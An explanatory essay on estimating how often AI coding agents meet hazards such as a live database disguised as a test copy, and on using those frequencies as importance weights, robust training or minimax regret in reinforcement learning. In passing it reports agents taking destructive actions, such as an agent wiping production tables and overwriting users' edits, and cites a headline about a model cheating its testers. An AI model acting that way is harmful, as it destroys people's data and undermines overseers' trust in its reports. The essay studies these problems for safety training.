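# Estimating how often AI agents meet hazardous situations in deployment, in order to set training weights

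## What training weights are and why they need deployment frequencies

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or messaging other agents. A coding agent receives a request from a programmer, issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gets stuck. Each command is a tool call. The whole run is called a session if a customer starts it, or an episode if the developer starts it for training.

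Developers train such agents partly by having them imitate good examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task in a practice environment, such as a mock codebase or a fake company with a fake inbox. An automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies a version of this to agent safety, in which the model makes several attempts at each task and the algorithm compares them. The score covers the whole attempt, including whether the agent used its tools safely and refused when it should have. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, teaches the agent from the states that its own actions lead to. What the agent learns therefore depends on which environments the developer supplies and how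 often each one comes up.

Some environments contain a hazardous situation: a state of the task and its surroundings in which some available action would cause serious harm, whether or not the agent takes it. Suppose a coding agent sometimes faces a production database, holding a business's live records, that looks exactly like a disposable test copy. Resetting a test copy is routine, while resetting the live one destroys the records. Say this happens in 1 of 5,000 real sessions. Something close to it did happen in July 2026, when a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and cleared the tables of a database, according to a screenshot described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. (Integration tests run a program together with its database, and they often wipe the database first to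 get a clean start.)

If training copied real use, a run of 50,000 episodes would contain about ten disguised production databases. That is very little to learn from, so developers add them to training far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach. The company's coding models tended to take destructive actions when they encountered a user's mid-task edits, so during reinforcement learning a simulated user kept making conflicting edits, and the model earned reward for leaving them alone. In the running example, the disguised production database appears in 1 of 10 training episodes, which is 500 times its real frequency.

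As a side effect, the oversampling can make an agent overestimate how common the danger is. An agent that has met the danger in one episode out of ten has good reason to behave as if one database in ten were live. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains too much on icy roads and then drives too slowly in fair weather. Training weights are meant to remove this side effect while keeping the extra practice.

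### The weight and what it does

Write $p(s)$ for the share of deployment sessions in which situation $s$ occurs, and $q(s)$ for its share of training episodes. The full set of $p$ values is the deployment distribution, and the full set of $q$ values is the training mix. The training weight of a situation is the quotient

$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

and each training episode counts in the update $w(s)$ times instead of once. Let $L(s)$ be any quantity the developer wants to average over situations, such as the agent's mean score in situation $s$. Then

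$$\sum_s q(s)\,w(s)\,L(s) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,L(s) \;=\; \sum_s p(s)\,L(s).$$

The $q$ cancels. A weighted average over the distorted training mix equals, in expectation, the plain average over real use.

With only two kinds of situation, the running example comes out like this:

| Situation | Deployment share $p$ | Training share $q$ | Weight $w$ | $q \times w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
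| Disguised production database | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Everything else | 0.9998 | 0.9 | about 1.11 | 0.9998 |

The last column adds up to 1, so the mean weight is 1 and the weighting leaves the overall size of the updates roughly unchanged. Of 10,000 training episodes, the 1,000 that contain the hazard together count as 2, and the other 9,000 together count as 9,998. The hazard's weighted frequency is therefore 2 in 10,000, or one in 5,000, which matches its frequency in deployment.

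When a thousand planted hazards count as two, those two units of weight rest on a thousand varied attempts. A training mix that matched deployment would have supplied only two attempts, and the result would have depended heavily on chance. The weight reflects only how often a hazard occurs, so if losing a customer's records is ten thousand times worse than asking an unnecessary question, the grader's scores have to reflect that difference.

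Statisticians call this procedure importance weighting. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. When many features describe a situation and there is no tidy list of categories, the same quotient is called a density ratio. *FIRE* (2022), a reinforcement learning method for deciding when to move and back up services in edge computing, uses importance weighting for rare events. It samples rare events more often than they occur and gives ordinary transitions the weight $(1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the true rate of rare events and $\hat\epsilon$ is the sampled rate. With $\epsilon = 1/5{,}000$ and $\hat\epsilon = 1/10$, the weight is 1.11, as in the table.

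The developer chooses the sampled rate in both that formula and the table, and so knows it exactly, but has to get the true rate from another source.

### Weighting the situation, not the trajectory

Training weights should apply to situations rather than trajectories, even though logs contain trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the situation, the agent's actions and the responses it received. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes the series of actions $a$ in situation $s$, and let $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ be the probabilities of that situation in deployment and in training. If the tools respond in the same way in both places, the same agent produces a given trajectory with probability proportional to $p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ in deployment and $q(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ in training. The ratio of the two is $p(s)/q(s)$, which depends only on the situation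 because the agent's behavior cancels.

Logs, however, come from an older agent, whose behavior does not cancel. Suppose the old agent always checked a database's address before resetting it. Then no log contains a reset without a check, so any trajectory with an unchecked reset has a deployment frequency of zero and gets a weight of zero. Training would discard exactly the episodes in which the new agent makes this serious mistake.

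Reinforcement learning has another "importance weight" that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Vision-EKIPL* (2025), a method for training models to reason about images, the weight is a ratio between two probabilities of the same *output* given the same situation. It corrects for the output having come from another source, and it doesn't depend on how common the situation is in real use. In *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021), the one-step learning method needs no correction when only the agent's choice of action comes from an altered distribution. It would need one if the designer also altered the sampling of the "exogenous uncertainty", meaning whatever is determined outside the agent, such as whether the database is live.

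The distinction is less clear when an agent's own earlier steps create the hazard, for example by connecting to a server that nobody mentioned, because $p$ then depends partly on the agent.

### Exposure and misbehaviour

The exposure rate is how often an agent meets a given hazardous situation in deployment. The misbehaviour rate is how often it acts wrongly there. If $f(s)$ is the probability that the agent fails once it is in situation $s$, then

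$$\text{misbehaviour rate} = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s).$$

Setting the weights requires each $p(s)$ in this sum, and these can't be worked out from the total alone. Suppose an agent meets the disguised database in 1 in 5,000 sessions and wipes it in 5% of those. It then wipes one database per 100,000 sessions. The rate would be the same if the agent met the database in 1 in 500 sessions and wiped it in 0.5% of them. But the correct weight for the hazardous episodes is 0.002 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

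Most published safety figures are misbehaviour rates. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, held each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had two models produce that turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Both models started from the same situations, so the gap reflects their conduct and suggests that misbehaviour rates can change while exposure stays the same. An earlier simulation had put GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.251%, a figure quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That simulation used a different sample of tasks and a different monitoring scheme, so comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol figures can't show whether exposure or conduct changed.

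Other figures come closer to $f(s)$. OpenAI also tested its models in mock workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and lookalike resources, without the confirmation policy that users get by default. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some misaligned outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. In another test, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), user changes were planted in the working files, and Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwriting them. Tests like these push exposure towards 100%, which is the right way to measure failure but doesn't show how often agents meet these situations in deployment.

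Dividing the misbehaviour rate by the failure probability would give exposure if both numbers concerned the same situation and the same conduct. At present they don't, because the simulated rate pools every sort of serious misbehaviour in office coding work, and the mock workplaces are deliberately harsher than ordinary ones.

Incident reports provide even less information. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said of the July deletions that GPT-5.6 had deleted files extremely rarely, in "a handful" of cases, when users had switched on full access and the model ran without a sandbox (a walled-off workspace). This counts only harms, and estimating the exposure rate would require the number of sessions in which the agent had full access and was about to handle a temporary directory in the way that went wrong, including sessions where no harm followed.

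The data for such a count may already exist. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user turns uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations, so hazards appear in the samples at roughly their natural frequency. But the graders labelled only misbehaviour in the model's final response and did not count the hazardous situations that preceded it. The researchers also suggest that, for very rare failures, evaluators could oversample conversations likely to contain them and then correct for the oversampling. This correction uses the same weighting identity, but for measurement instead of training. It is easier to apply in measurement because an evaluator who skews a sample of real traffic knows by how much.

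### Per what?

An exposure rate such as 1 in 5,000 is meaningless without a unit. Suppose deployment sessions average 50 tool calls, and 1 in 5,000 sessions includes a single call that touches the disguised database. The exposure rate is then 1 in 5,000 per session, or 1 in 250,000 per tool call. A developer who divides the per-call rate by a training share of 10% counted per episode gets a weight of 0.00004, which is fifty times too small, and nothing in the training run would reveal the error.

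This mix-up is easy to make because the available data come in different units. Anthropic analyses its public interface by individual tool call, since it has no reliable way to link customers' separate requests into sessions. For its own coding product, it can follow a session from start to finish. The company acknowledges that sampling by tool call over-represents long workflows with many repeated edits. Its finding that only 0.8% of actions on the public interface appear irreversible is a per-call figure. It also covers only the actions agents took, so it leaves out the times when an irreversible action was available and the agent chose something else. OpenAI reports some rates per 100,000 conversation turns and others per coding task.

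Run length also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistent, long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If sessions grow from 50 tool calls to 500 and the rate of hazardous situations per call stays the same, exposure per session rises about tenfold. When training scores whole episodes, it is natural to measure frequency per session, provided that episodes and sessions are of comparable length. If they aren't, the developer has to convert explicitly between the two.

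### What the weights take for granted

Reweighting changes how much each situation counts in training, but not what happens when the agent acts in it. The method therefore assumes covariate shift, which for an agent means that situations differ in frequency between training and deployment while the consequences of acting in each stay the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics but have the same relation between symptoms and disease. The database example satisfies the assumption if a reset is equally hard to undo in training and deployment. If the training environment restores every database from a nightly backup and real customers have no backups, the agent learns that resets do little lasting harm, and no value of $w$ will correct that.

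It also requires shared support, meaning that every situation possible in deployment must occur at least sometimes in training. Otherwise $q(s)$ is zero, the quotient is undefined, and there is no episode to weight. Jiang and colleagues build their analysis on this condition and warn that without it the trained agent can do badly in the missing situations. Training may include situations that never occur in deployment, because their weight is zero and they don't distort the average.

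Even when both conditions hold, the frequencies matter only in some situations. Jiang and colleagues show that a shift in frequencies can change the best action only where the agent cannot tell from what it has seen which situation it is in. If the database's address contained the word "production", a capable agent would leave it alone whether such databases were common or rare. The database in the running example is disguised for this reason, so the agent must act on the odds it learned in training.

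### The dispute

The weights therefore depend on $p$, which the developer does not choose and, for an agent not yet released, cannot yet observe. Some hold that developers should estimate $p$ from logs of earlier agents, or by some statistical substitute, and set the weights accordingly. Others think relying on a single estimate is too risky, since a wrong frequency makes the agent too timid or too reckless. They would rather train an agent that does tolerably well across a range of frequencies, such as 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, which in the running example means weights from 0.0002 to 0.02. A third group does not use deployment frequencies and chooses the training mix on other grounds. *SENTINEL*, for example, generates new training tasks from the agent's own failed attempts, so that the mix follows the agent's current weaknesses, however often customers run into them.

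## The case for measuring frequencies and weighting by them

An agent that can't tell whether a database is live has to act on the probability that it is. That probability depends on how often the agent meets live databases that look like test copies, and how often it meets real test copies. Suppose that of 5,000 deployment sessions, 249 involve a real test copy and 1 involves a live database that looks just like one. An agent about to reset such a database then has a 1 in 250 chance (0.4%) of destroying live records. In training, 10,000 episodes contain 1,000 disguised live databases and about 448 test copies, so the same calculation gives a 69% chance.

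Whether the gap matters depends on the agent's options. Suppose a wiped database is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary questions. The expected harm of resetting without asking is then equal to 40 questions at the deployment odds and 6,900 at the training odds. If the user is there to answer, the agent should ask in either case, because that takes only one question. But suppose the user has gone home, and the agent can only reset or stop work until morning, which is as bad as 200 questions. At the deployment odds, it should reset. An agent that has learned the training odds will stop all 250 times, which is as bad as 50,000 questions, to prevent one loss equal to 10,000.

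Anyone who would still want the agent to stop presumably thinks the loss is worse than 10,000 questions, and the grader's scores, rather than the frequencies, should account for that.

### What weighting does for an estimate

The statistical result behind this view comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). It concerns a statistician whose observations follow a different distribution from the population, as in sample surveys and designed experiments. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed outcomes most probable. The weighted version multiplies each observation's contribution by a number $w$:

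$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w(x_i)\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its outcome. Shimodaira shows that if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the density of $x_i$ in the population divided by its density in the observations. This weight minimizes the expected Kullback–Leibler loss, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, state that maximum likelihood loses consistency under covariate shift and that weighting by the density ratio restores it. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the right answer as the data grows.

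The condition about misspecification matters a great deal. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument that goes back to Shimodaira. If some $\theta^*$ is exactly right, then at every single input $x$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)\ge 0.$$

So $\theta^*$ does at least as well as any other parameter setting at each input, and therefore on any mix of inputs, and there is no need to weight the inputs. If we fit a straight line to a curve, however, no line fits everywhere, and the best one depends on where the points lie.

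Weighting still matters for large language models, even though they can fit very complicated relations. In the disguised database case, the live database and the test copy give the agent the same input, so no model of any size can reset one and spare the other. The agent has to respond to both in the same way, much as one line has to fit the whole curve, and the best compromise depends on how often each database comes up.

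### When a shifted curriculum changes the best policy

Jiang and colleagues make the same point for reinforcement learning. They study curricula, which are programs that choose training environments adaptively, usually ones where the agent still has a lot to learn. A curriculum changes how often each situation occurs in training, and they call the resulting mismatch with deployment "curriculum-induced covariate shift".

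Let $\tau$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far in an episode, and let $\pi$ be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In deployment, the expected future reward of that policy satisfies

$$V(\pi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\sum_s p(s)\,P(\tau\mid s)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,s).$$

Under the curriculum, $q(s)$ replaces $p(s)$ and everything else stays the same. If the history $\tau$ is possible in only one situation, the terms for all other situations are zero. Changing the frequency then only multiplies the remaining term by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. If $\tau$ is possible in several situations, changing their frequencies changes how much each one counts, which can change the best policy.

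Jiang and colleagues call the features that stay uncertain "aleatoric". These include features the agent could discover only by very burdensome means, which would cover a database's status if a coding agent had to wake the database's owner to learn it. Jiang (2023) repeats this analysis in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, and describes the mismatch as an alignment problem. The more freely a curriculum generates its own challenges, the less the developer can rely on the agent to behave sensibly in a particular setting.

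The simplest remedy is to sample the uncertain features at their deployment frequencies and use the curriculum to set everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It removes the bias, but the self-driving car then practises on ice only as often as ice occurs in deployment.

### How SAMPLR works

Their own algorithm, Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR), keeps the extra ice and changes what the agent learns from it. In the driving task it works like this:

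1. The algorithm stores the tracks on which the agent seems to have the most left to gain. Each episode either tries the agent on a new track, purely to score the track, or replays a stored one for training.
2. During a replay, a belief model applies Bayes' rule to the car's history, with the deployment frequencies as the prior. The result is a probability of ice on the road ahead.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the unvisited parts of the track from that belief.
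4. The second simulator carries out the agent's action and returns a reward and a next state. This is a "fictitious transition".
5. The learning update uses the fictitious reward and next state in place of the real ones, and so does the score that decides whether to keep the track.

The curriculum thus determines which histories the agent learns from, and the deployment frequencies determine what tends to follow each of them. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for the deployment frequencies, on every history that training covers. (The method also inherits a worst-case guarantee, minimax regret, from the curriculum it builds on.)

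The belief model for ice assumes that each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, whose mean is 1 in 16. After $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ dry ones, the distribution becomes Beta$(1+N_+,\,15+N_-)$. If a car finds ice on 5 of its first 20 tiles, the expected ice rate for the rest is 6/36, or one in six.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one was correct, and the agent wasn't told which. The apple was correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana was correct 30% of the time, for a reward of 10. Always eating the apple averages 2.1 and always eating the banana averages 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is less likely to be correct. The apple is better only if its probability of being correct is above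 10/13, or about 77%.

The researchers ran each method ten times for 200 million steps. Training at the deployment frequencies with no curriculum reached an average return of only about 1.0, because the agent struggled with the rooms. The ordinary curriculum did worst, because it kept switching which fruit was usually correct to expose the agent's mistakes, and the agent never settled on the banana. With naive grounding, the curriculum could vary the rooms but not the odds, and the agent learned to choose the banana whenever it reached the last room. SAMPLR is identical to naive grounding here, because the hidden fact affects only the final reward. In further runs, the ordinary curriculum reduced performance most when the true odds were close to 10/13, where a small shift can reverse the best choice.

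The second experiment used a car-racing game with invisible black ice, on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents on longer Formula 1 tracks that they had never seen. Scores rise with distance covered and speed. These are means over ten runs, with standard errors:

| Ice on the test tracks | Deployment frequencies, no curriculum | Ordinary curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
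|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in deployment (mean 1 in 16) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR trained the agent on more ice than the other methods did, and the agent performed better on icy tracks without doing worse at the deployment frequency of ice. Advocates of measurement hope for this kind of result. But SAMPLR only tied with naive grounding at the deployment frequency, so the case for it depends on its results on icier tracks.

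The ordinary curriculum failed even though its agents saw less ice than the others. This was unexpected, because in the icy-road story the driver sees too much ice in training and becomes timid. The curriculum favored tracks with little ice, which offered higher scores and so more room for improvement. The experiment shows that the wrong frequencies hurt, but not that oversampling makes an agent too cautious. It also didn't include a test of a plain loss weight of $p/q$.

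### Rare events with a known probability

Plain weights have been used for longer in work on rare events. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) assume a simulator in which the researcher can change the probability of a rare event. They raise that probability, then use importance weights to estimate how well a fixed policy would do at the true probability, and prove that their algorithms converge. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) use the same correction while improving the policy. Their method, OFFER, also learns which conditions to oversample to make the updates less noisy.

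*FIRE*, the edge-computing method, gives a step that ends in a server failure the weight $\epsilon/\hat\epsilon$, the true failure rate over the simulated one. The algorithm stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it moves that estimate in proportion to

$$w\left(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right)-Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The convergence proof relies on a cancellation: the simulated probability of each step times its weight equals the true probability. The weighted algorithm therefore has the same optimum as an unweighted one that trains at the true failure rate.

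The method sets $\hat\epsilon$ automatically, according to the share of total expected loss that comes from failures. In the database example, a loss of 10,000 in 1 of 5,000 sessions averages 2 per session. If all other losses also average 2 per session, then (ignoring later steps) the method would plant the hazard in half of all episodes and give each of those episodes a weight of 0.0004.

In simulations with a 1% failure rate, the weighted agent learned to keep a backup on a second server. The backup added storage costs in normal times, but agents trained without the oversampling had higher costs on average, and especially when a server failed.

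The researchers gave the algorithm the failure rate of 1%. If the true rate had been 0.1%, the algorithm would still have been guaranteed to converge, but to the best policy for a network with ten times as many failures as the real one. The developer can choose $\hat\epsilon$ freely because a poor choice only makes learning slower or noisier, whereas a wrong $\epsilon$ changes which policy the algorithm converges to.

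### Weights, resampling and priors

Developers can use a measured frequency to weight the loss, to resample the training mix, or to set the prior in a belief model. Weighting the loss keeps all the planted databases but counts each one less. Resampling uses the same weights to decide which episodes to train on. A run of 10,000 episodes would then contain only about two disguised live databases, so the agent would lose most of the extra practice.

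In a belief model, the frequency is only a starting point, which the agent's history then updates. This matters once the agent discovers the danger. Suppose it clears one table, notices customers' names in the next, and has to stop and restore what it deleted. With a loss weight of 0.002 on the whole episode, the recovery counts for almost nothing, although by then the agent knows that the database is live and the odds no longer matter. Under SAMPLR, the fictitious database is live too, because the history has already shown that the real one is, so the recovery counts in full. In principle, a developer using loss weights could get some of the same benefit by applying the low weight only to the steps before the discovery.

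SAMPLR is harder to implement, because the developer must be able to reset the simulator to any point in an episode and must know how probable each history is in each situation. Both are easy for ice on a race track. A mock codebase may be easy to restore from a snapshot, but the developer would still have to work out how likely a given set of file names is in a live database compared with a test copy. If the reset ends the episode, so that there is no recovery to practise, SAMPLR has no advantage over naive grounding, as in the fruit example.

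### Where the deployment frequency comes from

The main objection to these methods is that they all take the deployment distribution as known. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption and say that it often holds, because there are empirical data or because the designer sets the odds, as in games of chance. The version of *FIRE* for large networks uses the same failure probability for every state, because specifying each one may take too much work. The developer of a coding agent has a harder problem than either, because no rulebook gives the frequency of disguised databases and there are many kinds of hazard to cover.

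Jiang and colleagues reply that if sampling from deployment is costly, the developer can estimate the frequencies from whatever samples are available, even during training, and give the estimate to the belief model. This is reasonable, but they don't test it. Both of their experiments use the true distribution, and the belief model for the ice is exact.

Sampling error alone wouldn't rule out this approach. A count of $n$ hazards has a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 500,000 sessions containing about 100 disguised databases would be enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%. This assumes someone can recognise the hazard in each session, and that the next agent will meet the same kinds of sessions as the last.

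Supporters of measurement can also point out that training without weights still assumes a frequency. An unweighted run in effect uses an estimate that is 500 times too high, so an estimate only ten times too high would be fifty times closer. This seems a good argument against simply training on the distorted mix, but a weaker one against training the agent to do tolerably well over a range of frequencies.

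### Training from production traffic

At least one company has measured its traffic and used it to shape training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech built a single language model for more than 200 internal applications. The model now handles 116 million requests a month. The team sorted requests by task in two periods. Classification fell from 55.5% to 52.8% of requests, tool calling rose from 11.8% to 11.9%, and no category moved by more than about three percentage points. This shows that coarse frequencies, at least, can be measured and can stay fairly stable.

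The researchers then deliberately departed from those frequencies. Most requests came from a small number of templates with a few details filled in, so a random sample would have been full of near-copies. They instead sampled each template in proportion to the square root of its count, so a template with 10,000 requests gets 100 times as many examples as a template with one. Weighting each example by the square root of its template's count would restore the original frequencies. T-Tech had the counts, but Tsymboi and colleagues' recipe includes no such weight. The sampled requests made up about 20% of the data for the model's general skills, and a public collection of Russian instructions supplied the rest.

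The team set the training mix for tool use by hand. Their reward had encouraged the model to call a tool whenever it was in doubt. They corrected this by adding examples in which no tool was relevant, without changing the reward. This fits the claim that the training mix affects what a model does under uncertainty, but the team tuned the mix for good results, not to match a measured frequency.

The internal data seem to have helped a little. The deployed model scored 69.6 on a benchmark built from the company's own traffic, against 66.8 for a version trained by the same recipe without internal data, and the two scored about the same on the other tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from realistic frequencies and how much from training on the company's own kinds of request.

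Tsymboi and colleagues report no count of hazardous situations. Annotators sorted 2,500 production responses by type of failure, but this measures misbehaviour rather than exposure to hazards. The sample is also far too small for rare hazards. If 1 request in 5,000 involved a disguised production database, the sample would probably contain no such requests.

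## The case for not relying on an estimated frequency

Suppose a developer has no reliable count of disguised production databases, but is confident that agents meet them in between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 sessions. If the developer picked a number from the middle of that range and weighted by it, they would be treating a guess as a measurement. Robust training avoids this by preparing the agent for the whole range, while other methods choose the training mix based on what the agent still has to learn.

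### Training for the worst plausible frequency

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of deployment distributions that the developer finds plausible, and let $L_\theta(s)$ be the average loss in situation $s$ of an agent with parameters $\theta$. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_s p(s)\,L_\theta(s).$$

With rewards in place of losses, this becomes a max-min rule, which maximizes the lowest average reward that any plausible distribution could produce. The sum is linear in $p$, so the worst case lies at an extreme point of $\mathcal{P}$. With a single hazard, that point is one end of the range of plausible rates. If the agent does worse with disguised databases than elsewhere, the worst plausible rate is 1 in 500, and the hazard's training weight is 0.02 instead of 0.002.

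Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a version that needs no frequencies at all. They sort the training data into groups and let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every possible mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so the aim is to make the loss on that group as low as possible. Each group $g$ has an adjustable weight $u_g$. After drawing an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, the algorithm updates

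$$u_g \leftarrow u_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell},\qquad \text{rescales all the weights to sum to 1},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,u_g\nabla\ell .$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model improves on them, and the other groups' weights then catch up.

One of their tests used photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land, so a model could score well by looking at the background. The other tests concerned hair color in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). The table gives average accuracy and then accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

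| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights, all groups equal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised accuracy on the worst group by at least 11 points. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the photographs but failed on the sentences, where the model overfitted one rare group and did worse on the others. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that some fixed set of weights gives the robust solution if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss is not convex, and they construct a small example in which no fixed weights give that solution.

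A developer couldn't use this version unchanged on the database problem. If disguised live databases form one group and test copies another, the worst mixture contains only live databases, so an agent trained on it would never reset anything. Sagawa and colleagues warn that too broad a set of distributions produces overly pessimistic models. For hazards, the set needs limits on frequency, such as 1 in 500.

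### Robust training for language models

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to reinforcement learning for language models. The method groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the other attempts at that problem. The method then multiplies each advantage by a weight that grows with the recent average loss of the problem's group. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. In the main experiments, which used other benchmarks, average performance also improved.

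In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a sampler that picks the next data source to train on by highest score, which is the source's recent loss plus a bonus if it hasn't been sampled lately. This method had the best accuracy on the worst-performing source in five of six main comparisons. In one reinforcement learning test on common-sense questions, worst-source accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.9% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 87.7%. In supervised fine-tuning, the average fell slightly. The worst-performing source changed about 20 times per 1,000 steps in the reinforcement learning runs, so a weight fixed in advance would often have favored the wrong source.

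These results show that adaptive weights are practical in post-training, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about hazards, where robustness can require a larger tradeoff. A model can get better at hard mathematics without getting worse at easy mathematics. But an agent that can't tell a live database from a test copy can only handle live databases more safely if it also works more slowly on test copies.

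### Minimax regret

Worst-case training also has a weakness: a program rewarded for making the agent score badly will generate situations in which no agent could do well. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of mazes whose goal is unreachable. They instead minimize the largest regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what the best policy could have achieved in the same environment. An impossible maze produces no regret because even the best policy can't reach the goal.

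Their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent. An adversary proposes an environment, both agents attempt it, and the estimate is the second agent's score minus the first's. Training rewards the adversary and the second agent for widening the gap, and the first agent for closing it. Dennis and colleagues prove that if outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy.

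*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best argument for this approach. It studies agents that learn the wrong goal because the situations that would expose the mistake are rare in training. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so it can score well by going to that corner. The researchers prove that if such revealing situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and training stops within $\varepsilon\ge\alpha$ of the best average score (on a scale from 0 to 1), the agent may pursue the wrong goal. By contrast, an agent whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every deployment distribution.

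In two of their three tasks, agents trained on a fixed mix learned the right goal only when at least about 10% of the situations were telling. In the cheese task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% were. The most advanced method succeeded in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 were, but only if the researchers supplied the exact best score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than the fixed mix in the hardest task.

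This is a problem for deployment weights, because weighting shrinks a hazard's influence on training back to match its deployment frequency. An agent that ignores disguised databases loses at most 0.0002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training may well stop before it closes so small a gap. However, the mouse can see where the cheese is, and the main theorem likewise covers agents that can see which situation they are in. The guarantee is weaker when they can't.

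### The rules applied to the database

In the earlier case where the user has gone home, wiping a live database is as bad as asking 10,000 questions, and stopping until morning is as bad as asking 200. One session in 20 involves a database that looks like a test copy. If agents meet a disguised live database in 1 of 50,000 sessions, then 1 in 2,500 of these lookalikes is live, and resetting one does as much harm on average as asking 4 questions. That harm rises to 40 questions if the rate is 1 in 5,000 sessions, and to 400 if it is 1 in 500. Resetting is therefore better than stopping only if the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

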